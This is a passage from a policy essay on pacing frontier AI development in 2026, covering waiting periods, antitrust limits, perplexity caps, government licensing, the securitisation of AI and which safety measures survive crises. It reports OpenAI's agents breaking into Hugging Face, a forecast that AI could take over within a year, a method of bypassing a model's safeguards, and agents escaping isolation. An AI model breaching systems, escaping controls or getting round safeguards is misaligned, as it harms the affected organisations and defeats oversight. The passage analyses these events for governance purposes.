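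Waiting periods have a larger effect, because they apply to every new model and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland used it for two earlier milestones:

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
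|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. All these numbers come from a single model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

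Some critics thought the 14-day wait barely worth discussing. Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. Lifland was less critical and thought that even a short wait gives a company useful practice.

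### No assurance, and a lawsuit

Martin, like others before him, saw a prisoner's dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could give each company part of the assurance it wants about the other. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the industry. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But the political scientist David Karpf doubts that they will restrain anyone. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and the history of the Peach Bottom reactor supports his argument.

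An evaluator who cannot order a company to stop training a model could still be useful to its competitors. By working inside the company and reporting what it is training, the evaluator would shorten the time for which the company can hide a new model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of that time can determine whether an agreement lasts. Every leading company would need to have evaluators inside it, and they would need permission to share some of what they learn with the company's rivals.

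Agreeing on limits is also legally risky. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise to hold back better models can look like that kind of agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit nine days after Amodei's essay accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. When executives assure each other more clearly that they will all slow down, they also give more evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for conspiring.

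AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

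It isn't clear how much of an antitrust exemption companies need. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that they have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests, because existing law already leaves several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to contributors, and one of the positions it offered them was that courts can already tell genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion.

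The doubt probably matters least for cooperation that takes nothing away from customers, such as sharing a method for testing agents. An agreement to leave a better model unreleased for six months would deprive customers of that model, and this is the sort of agreement that would most reduce competitive pressure.

### Investors

When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Martin thought that even executives who sincerely wanted to slow down would face strong market pressure not to. The problem also extends beyond the companies, since forecasters expected spending on AI equipment and buildings to reach as much as 2.5% of American output in 2027.

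OpenAI stayed private, so it avoided daily stock market reactions to each pause, though its investors still expect a return. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's own listing. That criticism has some merit, because an offering that large gives a company money to train larger models and many more shareholders who expect growth.

Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, when it announced the training delay. They had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before. Parekh (2026) cites these figures from Reuters in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's prices are weak evidence of why people bought, but the rise does show that a listed developer can announce a short delay without an immediate fall in its share price, at least when its current products stay on sale. A year-long delay would test investors' patience much more.

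### Disagreement over what to limit

Suppose the companies trusted each other and the law allowed an agreement. They would still have to decide what to limit. In November Pachocki proposed using a measure called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each word or part of a word in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over the N steps, and perplexity is its exponential:

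Loss = −(1/N) Σ log p

Perplexity = exp(loss)

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a 1 in 8 chance would have a perplexity of 8. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Companies could adopt these limits individually, which might be easier to defend in court than a contract between them.

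Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, going back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures too and said he was responding in kind.

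This exchange is a small example of competitors copying each other's openness, much as players in the paid race experiment tended to copy a rival's last move. It also carries a risk, because the two published curves make it easy for the companies to see how close they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn they are close together take fewer precautions.

However, Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants. A limit on perplexity might therefore lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as the 1972 limit on missile launchers led the superpowers to fit more warheads to each missile.

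In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov compared downloadable models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov wrote that if this ratio also holds for frontier developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He was unsure that the ratio would hold for them, especially if a cap left them with no other way to improve.

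Other proposals would limit different things. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures, while Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The choice of limit affects competitors unequally. A company with excellent reinforcement learning and mediocre pretraining would lose little under a perplexity limit, and one with few chips would lose little under a cap on computing. Each company has an honest reason to think the measure it favours is the right one, but its rivals have reason to doubt that.

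### Whether restraint serves the leaders

Critics have said from the start that the leading companies want protection from competitors. On September 12 David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called Amodei's fears convenient because acting on them would crush his competition, and Chinese officials made a similar accusation. Audits and long waits are harder on small companies, so rules that require them could favour the leaders even if the leaders' motives are pure.

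Amodei answers that Anthropic is trying to make developers compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. For example, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

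Amodei's position on legislation is better evidence of his motives than his own account of them. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want companies that comply with AI legislation to escape liability for the harm they do. A company looking mainly for protection would probably ask for both the federal law and the exemption from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on these two points but thinks he understates a drawback of the race to the top. Anthropic stays at the front to pull other companies towards its standards, but this also makes them hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though with less force.

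The training delay and the 14-day wait partly meet Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic adopted both on its own, before any law required them. But they came eleven weeks later, and they are small enough that either side could still have doubts.

### What the accident changed

Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach. Because the two happened at about the same time, a simple comparison of the companies before and after July can't separate their effects.

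The order of events helps a little in separating the effects of the breach from those of the acceleration. Some of the calls for restraint came before the breach. Amodei and Hassabis had already spoken in favour of a joint pause in January. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to have that power. The employees who signed the July statement based their case on the automation of research. The acceleration also looks like the better explanation for Anthropic's training delay in November, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Two weeks before he announced the delay, several forecasters were revising their predictions after a METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought AI systems might be able to take over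 within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

The breach is more clearly a cause of OpenAI's pause in July than of the industry leaders' decision to speak together in September. The July pause followed directly from the breach, just as the September pause followed from the incidents on government websites. The breach probably also helped persuade the leaders to speak together, because it was a real example of lost control. But Coxon's resignation, the elections and the acceleration also pushed them to do so that week, and Musk replied two months after the breach and one hour after the essay.

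The breach led OpenAI to pause some of its work for a time, and its competitors mostly responded with statements. This is roughly what Tan's model predicts, because the developer without an accident sets the pace of development. AI's acceleration of AI development also gives developers a reason to hurry as well as a reason for fear. If AI can build better AI, a lead of a few weeks may grow instead of shrinking, which would increase the first-mover advantage.

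Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days when acting alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competitive pressure remained by December. Amodei called the 14-day wait a first small step, so part of the difference may be ordinary caution about an untried procedure. But if Anthropic believed 60 days was right and expected to lose little by waiting that long alone, it would have had less reason to stop at 14.

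## Who is blamed, and how governments frame the crisis

Only a government can impose the same waiting period on every frontier developer. But after an accident, officials may decide that the country needs the technology sooner, and offer developers money, contracts and exemptions from rules. Their choice depends partly on whom they and their voters blame for the accident.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

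The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security*. A speaker with some authority, such as a president, a general or a famous scientist, says that something precious is in danger and names the threat. This is only an attempt at securitisation unless an audience accepts the claim. Depending on the measure proposed, the audience may be voters, legislators, judges or the officials who would carry out the orders. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can do things that people would normally resist, such as spending in secret, skipping hearings or banning a product overnight.

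Suppose Halden's AI agent freezes payments at six banks, and the American treasury secretary says such agents could destroy the country's financial system. Most of Congress agrees and is ready to act within days, but it still has to decide who the enemy is. If it decides on the agents themselves, it might forbid any developer to release one as capable as Halden's. If it decides on a foreign intelligence service that could steal or copy such agents, it might pay Halden to build better ones. Both responses treat AI as a threat to national survival, but only the ban would slow developers down.

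### Why a foreign enemy changes the response

A government can fine a domestic company, withdraw its permits or order it to stop, but it has no such power over a foreign enemy, so it usually tries to become stronger instead. It also needs help from the domestic companies that understand the technology, which makes it reluctant to burden them. A politician who proposes restraint after a foreign attack risks looking like the enemy's helper. Since nobody expects the enemy to slow down, a country also expects to lose more by slowing down alone.

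When blame falls on a domestic company, the government can restrain that company. Competitive pressure falls if the new rules also bind the company's rivals, but it may not if the government punishes only the company at fault. Waymo, for example, grew after its rival Cruise collapsed.

Blame can also shift. Officials can recast an American accident as a foreign threat by asking what China would do with the same technology. Companies have a motive to encourage this, because governments treat a company better when they see it as a national asset than when they blame it for the accident. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted to confront China while they suspected it was responsible, and to cooperate with it once they suspected a rogue AI. Research on dangerous germs provides a real-world test, because the field went through two shocks 13 years apart and officials blamed a different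 culprit each time.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters called for death to America and praised Allah, and many people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from around half a billion dollars in fiscal 2001 to around $4 billion the next year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, increased its biodefence spending from about $50 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2003. In 2004 Congress added Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

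Much of the research money went into buildings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five American laboratories at the highest level of containment before the 2001 attacks and 15 in 2007, including at least one still in planning. The number of laboratories at the next level down that had registered to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The auditors found that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had in total.

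Congress tightened the rules over the same period. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred some people from handling dangerous agents, required background checks and made laboratories register the agents they held. The field had many more scientists in 2004 than in 2000, even though they worked under stricter rules.

The foreign explanation did not last long. In November 2001 the FBI published a profile that pointed to a lone man inside the United States, and in December the White House said the source increasingly looked domestic. Most of the money came after that. In a February 2003 speech to the United Nations about Iraq's weapons, Secretary of State Colin Powell still held up a small vial to show how little anthrax had shut down the Senate.

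In August 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He had studied anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had killed himself about a week earlier. The FBI closed the case in 2010. The following year a scientific panel concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt about Ivins remains. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the country's own biodefence scientists, and the country had responded to the attack by training and equipping many more of them.

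The new culprit led to new precautions. In February 2009 Fort Detrick's laboratory stopped most of its research to check its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered closer vetting of people who handle the most dangerous agents. But the government did not undo the expansion. By then the laboratories had staff, grants and local supporters, and officials could still cite the threat of future terrorists as a reason to keep the laboratories.

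### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, disclosed that one of its laboratories had failed to kill anthrax samples before passing them on. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with live bacteria. On July 1, staff clearing a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus found old vials of smallpox, two of which still contained live virus. Ten days later the CDC admitted that a flu laboratory had accidentally sent a deadly strain of bird flu to another federal laboratory. As far as anyone knows, nobody caught a disease from these accidents.

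The government's own laboratories caused the accidents, and no foreign power was involved. The CDC closed the two laboratories responsible and stopped shipments from its high-containment laboratories. On October 17 the White House, citing the accidents, paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which the NIH later exempted. On December 19, 2017, the NIH lifted the pause and replaced it with a case-by-case review.

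| | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Laboratory accidents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First suspects | Foreign terrorists or Iraq | Federal laboratories |
| Harm | 5 deaths, 17 illnesses | No known infections |
| Main response | NIH biodefence spending rose about thirtyfold in two years | Funding pause for about 20 projects |
| What lasted | Laboratories, stockpiles and stricter rules | Case-by-case review |

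The contrast fits the idea that a foreign enemy leads to expansion and a domestic culprit to restraint, but the shocks differed in much more than the culprit. The letters killed people just after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history, and Congress might have spent heavily on biodefence no matter who had sent them. An attack is also a stronger reason to build defences than a badly labelled vial is. The restraint of 2014 was tiny compared with the expansion of 2001, since the NIH kept spending more than $1 billion a year on biodefence during the pause.

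The pause also had little to do with the accidents themselves, since none of them came from an experiment to make a virus more dangerous. Critics had campaigned against those experiments since 2011, and the accidents gave them an opportunity to press their case.

The period from 2001 to 2008 is more informative than the contrast between the two shocks because it concerns a single event. Suspicion moved from foreigners to an American within three months, yet spending kept rising. By then officials were preparing for bioterrorism in general, and that threat remained when the police changed their minds about one suspect. In an AI crisis, the first explanation may therefore matter more than the correct one, at least if spending begins before investigators finish.

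Neither case involved a race between companies. But the 2014 pause applied to all federally funded American laboratories at once, so none fell behind another by stopping, though foreign or privately funded scientists could continue.

### Whether AI was already a security issue

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published in early 2025, Leicht placed technologies on a scale. At one end are aircraft carriers and the Manhattan Project, which security agencies ran or paid for. At the other are consumer electronics and the internet, which matter enormously to national power but stayed mostly in private hands. Leicht put AI nearer the internet. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and when Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate project, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. China's Communist Party also seemed to treat its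 AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

Leicht saw good reasons for this to continue. Investors were already paying for AI development, so the government had little to add and might scare investors away. Trump's supporters in the technology industry also wanted the government to stay out. Leicht suspected that many forecasts of securitisation came from people who would gain by it. Established developers could use security rules to keep out newcomers, defence firms could win contracts, and safety advocates could find a message that Republicans would listen to. If enough people planned for a takeover by security agencies, their planning could help bring it about. Leicht accepted that an outside shock could also do so.

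Before Trump's return to office, Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* described a security argument against AI regulation that was already working. A national commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned in 2021 that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to protect American dominance.

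Both accounts can be right. Leicht looked for exceptional measures, such as military control of laboratories, and found few. Responsible Statecraft looked at what persuaded Congress. Lawmakers had accepted that falling behind China was dangerous, so they left developers alone. In 2026 the government also began to take exceptional measures.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The announcement showed the model's power as much as its danger. It came three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so officials took their first big steps in response to what a model could do, before any accident on that scale.

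They hesitated at first. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge. He signed an order on June 2. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the relevant part works as follows:

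1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

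All of this is voluntary, and under the order, nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

Much of the order is about adopting AI faster. It directs agencies to expand AI tools for cyber defence, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them, and hire more security specialists. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order will keep the United States the global leader in AI. Like the policy on germ laboratories after 2001, the order added both supervision and capacity.

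Anthropic wanted more supervision than the order provided. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but asked for mandatory outside testing, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

### The ban on two models

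Ten days after the order, the government blocked two Anthropic models without any of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on June 12 that used export controls to forbid any foreign national from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export under American law. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

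The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

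Officials responded to a weakness in an American product with a law meant to keep technology from foreigners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. On the day the ban ended, the head of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In the statement lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the danger that controlled goods reach unauthorized users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

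Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Some observers thought the government was mainly punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over limits on military uses of its models. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer said the administration's priority had apparently become taking down Anthropic. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The dispute may explain why Anthropic got a ban and OpenAI a request,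 but not why officials restricted both companies' models.

### Licensing without a law

By July, officials were choosing which companies and agencies could use the latest models before general release, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

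Analysts with different politics described the result as licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order called pre-approval voluntary but made it compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* observed that Trump, who had come to office promising to repeal his predecessor's AI rules, now had far more control over developers than those rules had given anyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system the worst kind of licensing, because officials act after a release and follow no clear rules.

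Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* doubted that the administration had changed course. It argued that Trump has always preferred to govern by broad personal discretion, and that the order extended this habit to AI. This explanation fits the events of June better than a new commitment to safety would. An administration that had come to believe in regulation would probably have published the rules, but this one finished the details of its framework in early August and kept them secret. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not say which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

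Secrecy affects competition as well as accountability. Under a secret rule, Halden can't tell whether its main rival also had to wait 30 days, as it could under a public one, and may suspect that a rival with closer ties to the White House is waiting less. The Center for American Progress pointed out that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor in which his family has invested. This gives developers a reason to please officials, which they could do without being careful.

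### The "hoax"

In September, after the Hugging Face breach and a summer of similar disclosures, the leaders of several frontier developers called for a slower pace. In securitisation theory's terms, they were presenting AI itself to the public as a threat to human survival. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination.

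Trump rejected the claim two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports a series of posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He said only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He described the threat as a plot to make America lose, and included the people who warned about AI in it.

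*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) explains that Trump was putting the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia. His adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated campaign linked to the election season. This kind of blame makes positions on safety a test of party loyalty, so it's harder for Republicans to support rules even if they're worried.

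Yet in the same posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He was therefore willing to restrain AI companies himself but opposed rules that would bind everyone, including him.

### Two readings of the accord

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump hosted the heads of the companies he had mocked. On September 29, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

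1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding.

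On the favourable reading, the accord is the first step towards real rules. The president, who had denied two weeks earlier that there was a problem, endorsed outside audits and named the failure that the summer's breaches had exposed. All six companies accepted the same duties, so none falls behind another signatory by paying for an auditor. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended. Amodei signed too, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

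Critics say the accord protects the companies from rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still decide how much oversight they get. Some evidence for this view comes from Sacks, who is on the other side of the debate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled because the companies were now "accepting responsibility". A lawmaker who wants compulsory audits will have to explain why the voluntary ones aren't enough.

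The critical reading is better supported so far, because a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. An auditor's report that led a signatory to delay a model, or a law that copied the four layers, would change this assessment. Even if fully honoured, the accord would slow developers only a little, because it sets no limit on how quickly models improve.

The rest of that day's announcements were about speeding up AI. Trump launched a website that uses AI to deliver government services and promised not to "stifle" the technology. OpenAI presented new products meant to let AI work more independently.

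### The task force, the courts and the elections

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Putting an intelligence chief in charge moves AI further along Leicht's scale, regardless of what the task force does.

Judges can also accept or reject claims about national security, and US courts have split over the government's security argument against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* explains that in September a federal appeals court let the Pentagon keep labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a danger. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled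 that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Voters mostly blamed AI companies for other things. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that they attributed to data centres, and children's use of chatbots, as described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely.

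This kind of anger gives politicians a reason to restrain AI companies, whatever anyone thinks about extinction or China. It may also produce rules with little effect on the most advanced models, since a law about children's chatbots doesn't limit the next model's hacking ability.

Trump's own language softened around the election. He no longer dismissed the danger entirely, but he still judged every rule by how much it might set the country back in the race. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

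### Control without a shared delay

| Event in 2026 | Did it slow developers? | Did it move control to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Order on early access, June 2 | By up to 30 days, for those who take part | Partly |
| Export controls, June 12 | Yes, Anthropic's newest models for 19 days | Yes |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 26 | Yes, the broad launch by at least 12 days | Yes |
| Choice of early users, July | Unclear | Yes |
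| "Hoax" posts, September 14 | No | No |
| Accord, September 29 | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | No sign of it yet | Perhaps, to the intelligence agencies |
| Midterm elections, November 3 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Rejection of "robust regulation", November 19 | No | No |

The measures that slowed developers either delayed a model's release or, in Anthropic's case, cut off customers who already had access. None of these measures stopped a developer from training its next model or from using its current one in its own research, which is where AI now does most to speed up AI development. Security agencies also have little reason to want to stop that work. The June order lets them examine each covered model before most customers can use it, so they benefit when developers build better ones.

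The June restrictions also applied to one company at a time. While Fable was offline, Anthropic's customers could turn to GPT-5.5. The government had in effect made Anthropic wait alone, and developers are afraid to slow down because they could lose customers to rivals in this way. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that Chinese developers could gain in the same way if Washington kept limiting American models.

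Other governments noticed how easily Washington could cut off access to American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If they succeed, American control over these models will have led to another competitor.

A public law with the same waiting period for every frontier developer would avoid most of these problems in the United States. The new Congress can write one, but the law will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

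## Which safety measures gain from a crisis, and for how long

A crisis can strengthen one precaution and weaken another. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated its riskier experiments from the internet and paused its largest training run. Isolation makes experiments harder for foreign spies to reach and harder for an agent to escape, so even a government intent on winning a race has a reason to support it, but that reason doesn't apply to the pause.

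The table compares six measures. The last three columns are inferences from the cases so far, not measurements.

| Measure | Cost in speed | Can rivals see it? | After an accident | After a foreign attack | After a rival's advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Moderate, but severe at the highest level | Barely | Gains | Gains most | Holds or gains |
| Testing before release | Weeks to months | The release date, but not the quality of the tests | Gains | Hacking tests gain, long waits suffer | Shrinks |
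| Outside evaluators | Small | Yes, if they may report | Gains | Government testers may replace them | Holds if they keep secrets |
| Publication of safety findings | Small, but it informs rivals | Yes | Gains for a while | Suffers | Suffers |
| Limits on autonomous use | Large where AI does the research | Barely | Gains most | Suffers, above all in defence | Suffers |
| Delays to training | Up to the full length of the delay | Barely | Short pauses, mostly at the company at fault | Suffers | Suffers most |

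### Why security can survive a race

A company that protects its model weights also protects its lead. Suppose Halden is 26 weeks ahead of foreign developers, and its managers see a 20% chance that spies will steal the weights and wipe out that lead. The expected loss is 5.2 weeks, so three weeks of security work that stops the theft is worth doing even if no other developer does the same. If an attack on another company raises the managers' estimate to 40%, the same work saves an expected 10.4 weeks.

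Halden's four-month delay for outside testing uses up about 17 weeks of the lead and protects none of it. The delay may prevent a disaster, but only if no rival deploys an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Rivals would therefore have to delay too, and they will hesitate to do that if they can't see whether Halden is delaying.

Even security becomes too expensive at some point. For the stage at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's scale, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as protection against theft by foreign states. Anthropic had committed to stronger security for future models, but since February 2026 it has only recommended this level to the industry. A government frightened by a foreign attack might pay the extra cost of reaching it. According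 to the policy, developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to guard their weights against one another, so companies need this kind of security most when they are not cooperating.

After an accident, companies also try to keep their own models from getting out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger isolation for experiments that run model-written code, and fewer standing privileges on the company's internal systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought great cost and delays to its research. Unlike a pause, which ends unless someone renews it, these barriers stay in place until someone removes them, so they may outlast the alarm.

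### Testing, evaluators and publication

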